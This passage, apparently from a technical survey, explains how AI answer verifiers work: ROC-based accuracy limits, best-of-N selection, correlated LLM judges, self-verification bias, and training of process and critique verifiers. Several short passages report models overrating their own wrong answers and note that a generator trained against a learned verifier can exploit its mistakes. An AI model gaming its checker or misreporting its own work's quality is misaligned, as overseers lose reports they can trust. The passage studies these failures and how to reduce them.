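A stricter threshold can raise the ceiling, but it requires more attempts. Suppose the generator solves a task 40% of the time, and the verifier now accepts only 30% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. The ratio rises from 4.5 to 30, and the ceiling from 75% to 95%. But the system needs about eight attempts on average to get an answer accepted, up from two.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, used the verifier's *ROC curve* to work out how far this can go. The curve plots the verifier's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every threshold. Both rates fall as the threshold gets stricter. Using the curve's slope as the false positive rate approaches zero as the ratio in the odds formula gives the limit on accuracy with unlimited samples. If some right answers score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%.

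Best-of-N approaches the same limit. Because rejection sampling can stop as soon as an answer scores well, it does at least as well as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, as long as the ROC curve never bends upwards. But best-of-N has the practical advantages that the number of samples is fixed in advance and they can all be drawn at once.

A small trial can't reveal the limit, because performance with few samples depends on the other end of the ROC curve, where the verifier accepts nearly everything. On GSM8K, Dorner and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B to check answers from a smaller model. The two verifiers gave the same accuracy with few samples, but a gap opened as the number grew, so a developer who chose the cheaper one after a small trial would have missed the difference. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also accounts for the generator's coverage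 of good answers. It relates this coverage and the ROC curve to how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

### Choosing the best of N

Many answers, such as essays and designs, are better or worse instead of simply right or wrong. For these, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, prove a simple result about best-of-N. If ρ is the correlation between the verifier's score and true quality, then

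expected gain in quality = ρ × expected highest score among *N* samples

Quality and scores are both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The proof splits an answer's quality into ρ times its score and a remainder independent of the score. Best-of-N selects answers by score alone, so the remainder averages zero among the answers it picks.

With 16 samples, the highest score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing that sample improves quality by the full 1.77 if the verifier is perfect, but by only 0.88 if its scores have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5 with quality. Extra samples make up for a poor verifier slowly, because the expected highest score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples. A verifier with a correlation of 0.5 needs about 31 samples to match a perfect one with four. Reddy M and Karmakar also give an approximation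 for very large *N*, in which an imperfect verifier needs *N*^(1/ρ²) samples to match a perfect one with *N*, but here it would give 256, about eight times too many.

The result assumes that the samples are independent and that scores and quality follow a joint normal distribution. Where these assumptions failed, the formula overestimated the gain in some cases and underestimated it in others. In a test with small synthetic programs, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with quality achieved only 32% of a perfect verifier's gain at 4,096 samples. Language-model judges with a correlation of only about 0.12 achieved 74% at 32 samples.

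An ordinary correlation is a poor measure of how well a verifier ranks answers, especially at the top. When Reddy M and Karmakar estimated the correlation from ranks instead, their predictions for the language-model judges had a median error of about 4%. Using ranks removes the assumption that scores are normally distributed, but the method still assumes a particular form of dependence between score and quality.

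More samples can even make the result worse. In a smaller version of the program test, the true quality of the selected program peaked at around 512 samples and then fell, while the verifier's score kept rising. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Dorner and colleagues show that this can happen only if the ROC curve bends upwards somewhere, which means that some group of answers contains a smaller share of right ones than a lower-scoring group.

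The correlation also has to hold among candidates for the same task. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four candidate answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of this correlation came from differences in answer quality between prompts, which don't help in choosing between answers to the same prompt. Within prompts the correlation was 0.27, and picking the top-scored answer achieved 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over a random choice. The normal-distribution formula predicts 27%.

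Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of comparisons. When Landesberg instead asked it which of two answers was better, it captured 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. That test included some very easy pairs, and the benefit was less consistent with four candidates.

### Stacking checks

A system can also require an answer to pass several verifiers. If their mistakes are independent, their ratios multiply. Two verifiers like the one at the start have a combined ratio of 4.5 × 4.5, or about 20, which raises the strong generator's precision from 91.3% to 97.9%. Yield falls to 57.9%, because each verifier rejects some right answers. If the two make identical mistakes, the second adds nothing, because it accepts every answer the first accepted.

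The table shows how the combined result depends on the rule and on whether the errors are independent. The generator is right on 70% of tasks, and each verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Rule for accepting an answer | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 90% | 20% | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Two independent verifiers, both accept | 81% | 4% | 97.9% | 57.9% |
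| Two with identical errors, both accept | 90% | 20% | 91.3% | 69.0% |
| Two independent verifiers, either accepts | 99% | 36% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Three independent verifiers, at least two accept | 97.2% | 10.4% | 95.6% | 71.2% |

Real pairs of verifiers usually fall between independent and identical. To find out what a second verifier adds, a developer has to measure its error rates on answers that passed the first. Suppose it still accepts 90% of the right answers but accepts half of the 60 wrong ones, because they are unusually convincing. Precision then reaches 95.0% instead of 97.9%.

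The majority vote in the last row improves both precision and yield, which helps explain the appeal of judging panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much of that benefit remains when the judges are real models. The panel had nine models from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label from 100 human annotators counted as correct.

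Kohli recorded each judge's errors, calculated the correlation for every pair of judges, and took the average, φ. A formula from survey statistics then converts *k* correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

The average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges amounted to 2.18 effective votes. Five judges already provided 1.96. If the average correlation stayed the same, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

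The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best single member was right on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same individual error rates but independent errors, the panel reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

The estimate of two effective votes comes from a task on which people often disagree, and Kohli deliberately included many contested items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. Still, the estimate was between 2.0 and 2.5 on two other sets of sentence pairs and on a test where judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. Weighting judges by their accuracy recovered little of the lost benefit. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* proposes modelling the shared errors directly, and warns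 that methods which ignore them can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

Asking the same judge again has a similar problem. Suppose a judge accepts each right answer on 90% of calls. A quarter of the wrong answers are convincing and pass on 80% of calls, while the others never pass, so the false positive rate is 20%. A majority vote over many calls accepts every right answer and every convincing wrong one. Yield rises, but the ratio of true to false positive rates drops from 4.5 to 4, and precision for the strong generator falls from 91.3% to 90.3%.

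Iyengar shows that extra calls lower the ceiling on a task when they raise the false positive rate by a larger factor than the true positive rate. The eight language-model judges met this condition on MATH-500, where a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of them, but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

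## When is checking easier than solving, and should the checker be a different model?

Checking is easier than solving when a right answer has a property that a verifier can test without solving the problem. In a completed Sudoku, each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes must contain every digit from 1 to 9. Those 27 checks are simple, whereas solving a hard puzzle can take many wrong guesses. But nothing about the date "4 March" shows that it is an obscure person's birthday, so a verifier must either look the birthday up or have already learned it.

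The *generation–verification gap* is the amount by which a model is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. A model with no gap gains little from checking its own work. A different model can still help, because it may contain information the generator lacks or make different mistakes. In most experiments so far, a different model has been the better checker, although models from different companies share many errors.

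### Where the gap comes from

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic gaps between solving and checking. In computational tasks such as Sudoku, the gap comes from search. As *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out, anyone with a verifier can build a generator by proposing candidates and testing each one until one passes. Generating is harder because the failed candidates take computation too. For Sudoku on larger grids, and for many other puzzles, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP problem, which is still open.

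Some calculations have almost no gap. To check the product of two small matrices, a model more or less has to multiply them again. (A randomised shortcut exists, but it saves little on a 4 × 4 matrix.)

People show the aesthetic gap when they recognise great prose that they couldn't write themselves. A verifier can only estimate the quality of an essay, so picking the one with the highest score raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good essay, whereas passing all 27 checks guarantees a valid Sudoku grid.

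### Recognising a fact

People often recognise a name that they can't recall, and language models show a similar difference. Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained eight open-weight models on paraphrases of them. All eight learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, though the gap usually closed with more training. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while the ability to recognise them declined more slowly. A model is therefore most likely to recognise a fact it can't produce when it has seen the fact only a few times or has partly lost it.

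Basketball scores show how much easier checking can be than solving. On games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 at low reasoning effort gave the right final score half the time. When asked to check a proposed score, it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. Suppose two people give different scores for a game, one of them is right, and the model judges each score separately. If its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time and only the wrong score 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither.

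Those wrong scores were altered versions of the right ones, not GPT 5.4's own mistakes. A model that has learned a wrong score may both produce and accept it, so GPT 5.4's false positive rate could be well above the 12% in this test when it checks its own answers.

Facts that change cause a different problem for checkers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer to an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers when checking. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a milder form of this mistake with the weekly Billboard song chart. They were worse at rejecting a wrong song for a chart position if it had held that position a week earlier or later.

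Raising the reasoning effort setting did not close the factual gap. It barely changed how well the models produced or recognised facts overall, though it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether true or false.

### Lists with something missing

A list that must be complete is easy to check for wrong entries but hard to check for missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", and had them either judge one word at a time or list every word that fitted the rule. It scored both tasks by F1, which combines precision with *recall*, the share of the right words that the model found. As Qwen2.5 models grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, their judging score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 and their listing score from 0.26 to 0.48. The rule and all the words were in the prompt, so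 missing knowledge can't explain the difference.

This is a generation–verification gap, but it doesn't make the finished list easy to verify. A reviewer can find wrong entries by testing each one on the list, but finding a missing entry requires going back through all the candidates, which is the original task. When Chen and colleagues planted errors in answer keys, models detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. On the word task, models detected wrong entries at a rate 30 percentage points above their false alarm rate on clean keys. For missing entries, the difference was 9 points, which could be due to chance.

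Extended reasoning largely solved the listing problem where a simple rule existed. Turning on low-effort reasoning raised GPT-5.1's listing score from 0.67 to 0.98, close to its judging score. Claude Opus 4.8's listing score rose from 0.88 to 0.96. A model that reasons before answering can go through the words one by one. Writing the rule as a short program worked just as well, even for small Qwen models.

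Test suites are harder, because they have to accept every correct program, including ones that nobody has written yet. Qwen2.5 models that judged individual programs at an F1 of 0.74 to 0.90 wrote suites that accepted only 19–42% of correct programs. Usually the suite ran properly but contained the wrong expected output. Reasoning did not improve GPT-5.1's suites. It greatly improved Opus 4.8's, but they remained worse than that model's direct judgments.

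One safeguard is to run each suite on a program known to be correct and discard the suite if it rejects that program. After this filtering, the Qwen suites rejected about 5% or less of correct programs, down from 58–81%. However, only 20–39% of the suites passed the filter, and the method requires a program already known to be correct.

### The same model, the same family or a different one

Lu and colleagues compared checkers directly. They measured how well 37 open-weight models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, solved problems from nine benchmarks. Most of their verification results come from 21 models in four families: Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek. All 21 had further training after their initial training on text. The rest were *base models*, which had only the initial training.

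The benchmarks covered several kinds of work:

- mathematics, with GSM8K word problems and the harder AIME competition problems;
- three sets of generated problems, which were Sudoku, matrix multiplication and 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true or false values satisfying a list of conditions;
- knowledge and common sense, with GPQA, CSQA, and the science and social science parts of MMLU, a large set of exam questions.

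Lu and colleagues compared verifier gain when a model checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from models in different families. The verifier received the problem and a proposed answer, wrote out its reasoning, and ended with "correct" or "incorrect".

Self-verification gave the smallest gains, checking by another model in the same family gave slightly larger ones, and checking by a model from a different family gave the largest. The strong reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families gained very little from self-verification. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more of their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those from other families.

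Training had a similar effect. It improved solving over the base versions by an average of 8.2% for Qwen2.5 models and 35.4% for Qwen3 models. Both families also became better at checking other families' answers, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification.

Lu and colleagues propose two explanations, one of which is that a verifier tends to accept solutions that resemble its own. They converted solutions into vectors that represent their meaning and measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers whose solutions were more similar to the generator's accepted more wrong answers and helped less.

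The other explanation is that reasoning models already check their work as they solve, as the frequent "let me check" phrases in Qwen3 and DeepSeek outputs suggest. By the time such a model answers, it may have caught most of the mistakes it can catch, so a second pass adds little. This fits the results, but testing it directly would require suppressing the checks during solving and measuring whether the second pass became more useful.

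The size of the cross-family advantage is also uncertain, because verifier gain shrinks when the generator is already accurate. Qwen3 is an accurate generator, and the models it checks from other families are often weaker. The false positive rates are better evidence because they don't depend directly on how often the generator is right. But they can still depend on which model made the mistakes, as Iyengar found with unit tests.

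Family names are also only a rough guide to how similar two models are. The DeepSeek models in the study are smaller versions built on Qwen models, but they count as a different family from Qwen. A developer choosing a verifier would learn more from comparing the models' mistakes than their family names.

### Which tasks gain most from checking

In all three settings, verification helped most on AIME, GSM8K, 3SAT and Sudoku. It helped less on the knowledge tests, where Lu and colleagues argue that checking an answer requires essentially the same knowledge as finding it.

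That seems to conflict with the basketball scores, where GPT 5.4 recognised answers much better than it recalled them. The question format probably explains much of the difference. CSQA, GPQA and MMLU are multiple-choice tests, so the generator only has to recognise the right answer among the options, and a verifier then repeats the same task. Checking may help more on open questions about half-remembered facts.

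Agents have a further advantage because they can run their work and see what happens. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work through a command line. After completing a solution, they tried to verify it 99.5% of the time. When a check signalled an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Across the ten agents, the repair rate had a correlation of 0.98 with overall accuracy. Reminding these agents to check would add almost nothing. They need checks that catch more errors and a better ability to fix the errors they find.

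### Do models accept their own mistakes more readily?

A model that accepts most of its own wrong answers may accept most answers in general, or its mistakes may convince every verifier. An experiment has to rule out both possibilities to show that a model favours its own mistakes.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment on medical images. They tested six small open-weight models on five sets of questions, on topics such as which organ an image shows or where a finding is. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Their *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, was about 55%, where guessing gives 50%. These figures imply that the models accepted roughly 82% of right answers. Acceptance is therefore very weak evidence that an answer is right,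 since it multiplies the odds by only about 1.15.

For the main test, Jin and colleagues collected 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one without being told which model had written it. Because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance among the 122,364 verdicts was a mistake. They then used a statistical model to estimate separately how lenient each verifier was, how convincing each generator's mistakes were to verifiers in general, and how acceptance changed when the verifier and generator were the same model.

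They reported this last effect as an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a verifier accepts its own mistakes divided by the odds that it accepts other models' mistakes. The odds are the number of answers accepted divided by the number rejected. A ratio of 1 would mean no favouritism. All six models were more likely to accept their own mistakes, with ratios from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B.

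For example, if a verifier accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, its odds of accepting one are 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.32 would raise those odds to 0.58 for its own wrong answers, so it would accept 37% of them. A ratio of 8.53 would raise the share to 68%. If the generator is right 70% of the time and the verifier accepts 90% of right answers, precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) would be 91% with an outside verifier and 85% or 76% with self-verification, depending on the odds ratio.

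A model might also favour its own right answers, which would do no harm. Jin and colleagues tested this with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers. For right answers, the difference was 10.5 points. General self-preference therefore accounts for much of the effect. The extra leniency towards errors varied between models, and was large for Gemma 4 but close to zero or negative for three of the others.

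The bias probably extends beyond images, since DeepSeek found in its work on DeepSeekMath-V2 that a model trained to write proofs overrated its own proofs.

### Why a fresh attempt is not enough

Hiding the proposed answer to avoid biasing the verifier corrected few errors in a test by Jin and colleagues. They had the models answer 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. Only 8% of the new answers were right, and 76% repeated the original error or were compatible with it. The models had trouble reading the image, and looking at it again did not fix that.

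MirageCheck turns checking into a narrower task for the same model. Suppose the original answer places a lesion in the left lung, and a fresh attempt places it in the right. The model writes a neutral question about this disagreement, asking which side the lesion is on. A new run receives only the image and that question, and records an observation. Another run compares the observation with the two answers, without being told which was the original. The system keeps the original only if the observation supports it.

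Across all the tests, MirageCheck accepted 40% of wrong answers, compared with 59% for the best competing method. But it also rejected more right answers, so balanced accuracy rose only from 58% to 61%, which is still low.

Jin and colleagues also fed the verdicts back to the generator for five rounds of correction. Accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary self-verification but stayed at 41.3% with MirageCheck, so better checking prevented the decline but barely improved accuracy. These results come from small models on a task where solving and checking depend on the same visual skill. In a separate comparison, five models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

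### Training a model to check itself

These studies mostly tested models as their developers released them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, instead trained models to judge their own answers. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and a standard set of mathematics problems.

In each round, the model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program compared their final answers with the reference answer. The researchers picked equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, asked the model to judge them, and rewarded it only for correct verdicts. They used equal numbers because otherwise the model could earn most of the reward by always giving the more common verdict.

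The table compares this with ordinary training, which rewards the model for solving problems, and with training that alternates between the two. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Model | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to self-verify | Accuracy, alternating | Tokens per answer, trained to solve | Tokens per answer, trained to self-verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
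| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge their own answers solved about as many problems as models trained to solve them, and used far fewer tokens, about a quarter as many for the 7-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the model noticing its errors as it works, instead of going through checks that change nothing. To test the idea, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partly finished solutions and had the 7-billion-parameter models continue them. The model trained to judge its own answers recovered from the mistakes more often than the one trained to solve problems.

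Better judgment also made voting more useful. For the smallest model, adding its own verdicts to a majority vote raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.2% to 56.4%. For the model trained only to solve, the same step lowered accuracy from 54.2% to 53.0%.

Chen and colleagues argue that learning to check improves solving, but learning to solve does not improve checking. Their results for the smallest model support this. When it judged another model's solutions, training to solve left its accuracy at 46%, while training to self-verify raised it to 62%. For the largest model, however, training to solve raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.8%, almost as much as training to self-verify, which raised it to 69.5%. The difference may therefore shrink further in even larger models.

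The experiment still relied on an external verifier, since a program used reference answers to determine which verdicts were right. It also did not compare the trained self-verifiers with a different model given the same training. It shows that small models can get much better at verifying their own answers in mathematics, but it does not show that they can match an outside checker.

### Disagreement between models as a warning

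A second model can flag likely errors without writing a verdict. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the question and the generator's answer, and measured how improbable it found each token of the answer. In their example, the generator says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The second model gives "1942" a low probability, which suggests an error. The score is a *perplexity*:

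perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

For a one-token answer, a probability of 50% gives a perplexity of 2, and a probability of 1% gives 100.

*AUROC* measures how well a warning score detects errors. It is the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher score than a right one, so guessing gives 0.5. On MMLU, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the generator's own uncertainty. An outside signal is most useful when the generator is confident and wrong, because the generator's own uncertainty then gives no warning.

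The next table compares several signals for pairs in which the second model was more accurate than the generator by over five percentage points. The models answered the trivia questions in TriviaQA with and without a supporting text.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity on the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
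| Second model's general uncertainty while reading the answer | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Second model's reply when asked if the answer is right | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Whether the second model gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Variation in meaning among ten answers from the generator | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

Asking the second model for an immediate yes or no was close to useless for these small models, which had at most 8 billion parameters. Having it solve the problem separately worked best on three of the four tests, and by a wide margin on GSM8K. This takes more compute, because the model has to write an answer instead of reading one. Perplexity also penalises unfamiliar wording, so a correct answer phrased unexpectedly can look like an error.

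The second model did not always have to be stronger. On MMLU, how much more accurate it was made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of similar size in different families. On TriviaQA, a stronger second model helped, presumably because it knew more of the answers. The signal could fail completely when two models had nearly the same accuracy and the same gaps in knowledge. For Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA, Qwen-7B's perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Gorbett and Jana found that Mistral-7B's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85.

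Shared errors limit every method that relies on a second model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random picks among three wrong options would match a third of the time. The overlap was greater for larger and more accurate models. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time on historical stock prices, but failed on the same questions over twice as often as chance would predict.

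It is hard to predict how much a verifier from a different model family will help among the strongest current models. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, better models were better at checking answers from other families, but none of the models had more than 72 billion parameters. If errors become more alike as models improve, some of that advantage could disappear. A developer can test this by collecting the generator's wrong answers and measuring how many each candidate verifier accepts.

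## How are verifier models built and trained?

Developers build most verifier models from ordinary language models, either by training them on solutions labelled right or wrong or by prompting them to act as judges without further training. For trained verifiers, the main difficulty is getting good labels. A program can label solutions with little effort by checking their final answers, but this ignores the reasoning, which experts can judge but are expensive to hire. Since 2021, researchers have tried to get labels of nearly expert quality with less expert time, though recent verifiers for hard mathematics still start from expert judgments.

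### Labels from final answers

To train their 2021 verifier, Cobbe and colleagues first trained a generator on the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. They then sampled 100 solutions to each problem from the generator, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier on the roughly 750,000 labelled solutions. People had written the problems and reference answers, so nobody had to read the generator's solutions to label them.

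The generator was trained for only two passes over the training problems. With more passes, its solutions became too similar, and fewer problems had a correct answer among the 100 attempts.

Cobbe and colleagues' verifier predicted after every token whether the solution would be right. This worked better than a single prediction at the end. They suggest that it pushed the model to judge the reasoning throughout instead of memorising right answers.

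Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues, because a small verifier paired with a large generator did much better than a large verifier paired with a small generator. Accuracy peaked at about 400 candidates per problem and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

Labels based on final answers also count a solution as right when faulty reasoning happens to reach the correct answer. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *OPV*, used a verifier that reads the reasoning to check a widely used training set of 674,000 mathematical solutions that had passed only a final-answer check. The verifier flagged 8% of them, and experts who reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions agreed with 88% of the flags. At least 7% of the solutions in the set therefore probably contained faulty reasoning. Some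 had changed the problem or added a false condition.

### Labels for each step

Training a process verifier requires a label for every step of a solution. In 2023, a team at OpenAI collected 800,000 of these labels from people. On MATH, the resulting process verifier clearly outperformed an outcome verifier, and the system solved 78% of a representative sample of problems. Labeling each step solved the problem of rewarding solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, but it required people with the right skills to read every step.

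In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found a way to label solution steps without human annotators. To test a step, they cut the solution off at that point and had a second model, the *completer*, finish it eight times. They counted the step as good if at least one attempt reached the reference answer.

Suppose a solution to the apple problem starts with 23 + 6 = 29 and then gives 29 as the answer. The first step is labeled good because the completer can still reach the correct answer from it by subtracting the 20 apples used for lunch. The second step is labeled bad because no continuation can reach the correct answer once the solution has given 29. The labels show where the solution went wrong, which a final-answer check can't do.

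This produced about 440,000 labelled solutions. The verifier scored each step of a new solution and used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. The table shows the accuracy of DeepSeek-67B, a model from 2023, when each method chose from 256 solutions per problem.

| Method of selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 88.2% | 45.4% |
| Outcome verifier | 92.6% | 45.3% |
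| Process verifier | 93.3% | 47.0% |
| Process verifier combined with vote | 92.5% | 48.1% |

The process verifier had a larger advantage over the outcome verifier on MATH-500 than on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because GSM8K problems need fewer steps, so judging the whole solution works well enough.

The automatic labels mark some wrong steps as good and some right steps as bad. If the completer has a 10% chance of recovering from a wrong step on each attempt, the wrong step has a 57% chance of getting a good label, because only one of eight attempts needs to succeed. If the step is right but the rest of the problem is so hard that the completer succeeds only 10% of the time, all eight attempts have a 43% chance of failing, which gives the right step a bad label.

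*SPARE* (2025) found that automatic labels of this kind were about 85% accurate on GSM8K. If errors were independent, only 44% of five-step solutions would have every step labelled correctly. *SPARE* also compared verifiers on MATH problems. A verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels scored 29.5, while one trained on a smaller set of human-labelled solutions scored 62.6. The two started from different base models, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

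The method also takes a lot of computing, because a ten-step solution needs 80 completions. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) reduces the computing needed by using a binary search to find the first error. The completer starts from the middle of the solution. If every attempt fails, the error is probably in the first half; otherwise the search moves to the second half. A 16-step solution then needs tests at about four points instead of 16. *Athena* (2025) instead tries to make the labels more accurate. It labels each step with both a weak and a strong completer and keeps only the labels on which they agree.

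More recent work uses formal verification tools to label the steps. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a process verifier is still a learned model, so a generator trained against it can exploit its mistakes.

### Scores or critiques

The verifiers in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and *Math-Shepherd* are discriminative: they read a solution and output a score, without writing any reasoning. The usual training method penalises a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. If *y* is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* is the verifier's score between 0 and 1, then

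loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

A correct solution scored 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and one scored 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. For a process verifier, the training loss is the sum of the losses for all the steps.

A generative verifier writes a critique of a solution and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the solution is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes". Writing the critique first gives the verifier room to redo calculations before it answers, just as a chain of thought helps a generator. A developer can also sample several critiques and average their scores. A critique can easily be longer than the solution, so writing one takes much more compute than reading the solution once.

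A model can do this with only a prompt, but training improves the critiques. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, used a recipe with five steps:

1. The generator writes four solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, or 30,000 in all.
2. A stronger *teacher* model, GPT-4o, receives each solution together with the reference solution. It writes four critiques, each ending in a verdict.
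3. A program discards every critique whose verdict disagrees with the final-answer check.
4. The researchers balance the remaining critiques so that half say "Yes" and half say "No".
5. They fine-tune a smaller *student* model to write these critiques when it sees only the problem and the proposed solution.

The reference solution makes the teacher's task easier because the teacher can compare the solution it is checking against the reference instead of solving the problem itself. The student has to learn to find errors without the reference.

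The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier matched the accuracy of a prompted version of the same model while using up to 16 times less computing. Single critiques were still unreliable, and Singhi and colleagues usually needed at least 32 per solution for good results.

The program in step 3 checks only the verdict, so it can keep a critique that reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason, which is the same problem as with lucky solutions. Suppose a wrong solution has an arithmetic slip in its last line, but the teacher's critique objects to the second line, which is correct. The verdict "No" is still right, so the critique passes the filter and the student learns from a bad explanation.

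### Invented faults and a verifier for critiques

The problem is more serious for proofs, which usually have no final answer to match and where the critique has to guide the repair. In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical language. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes its training.

DeepSeek researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics, and had one of the company's existing models write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a sound proof with small errors or missing details received 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap received 0.

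The team then trained a generative verifier by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The verifier listed the faults it found in a proof and gave a score. If *s* is the expert's score and *s′* the verifier's, then

score reward = 1 − |*s′* − *s*|

If the expert scored a proof 0.5, a verifier that also gave it 0.5 earned the full reward of 1, and one that gave it 0 or 1 earned 0.5. A verifier that didn't use the required format earned nothing.

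This reward doesn't depend on which faults the verifier lists. Suppose a proof deserves 0.5 because it omits a special case. A verifier can earn full reward by scoring it 0.5 and listing a correct lemma as the fault. A generator that receives this critique would then try to repair the lemma and still omit the special case.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second verifier, which they call a *meta-verifier*, to judge critiques. Mathematicians scored a set of critiques as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the faults were real and justified the score. The meta-verifier learned to predict these scores in the same way that the first verifier had learned to score proofs. The team then continued training the first verifier with a new reward:

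reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's score for the critique

Because the reward terms are multiplied, a correct score with a worthless critique now earns no reward. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. However, the meta-verifier measured that improvement, and the verifier had been trained to get high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore come from critiques that the meta-verifier rates highly but an expert would not.

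### Training the generator to admit errors

The next step was to train a generator, using the verifier's score for each proof as the reward. An external critique helped the generator fix its mistakes, but the generator overrated its own proofs even when the verifier could easily find faults in them.

Shao and colleagues therefore rewarded the generator for both the proof and an honest assessment of it:

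reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score)

The verifier supplies the proof score. The self-assessment score is the closeness of the generator's own score to the verifier's, multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating of the generator's critique. The table shows the reward when the format is right and the critique gets full marks.

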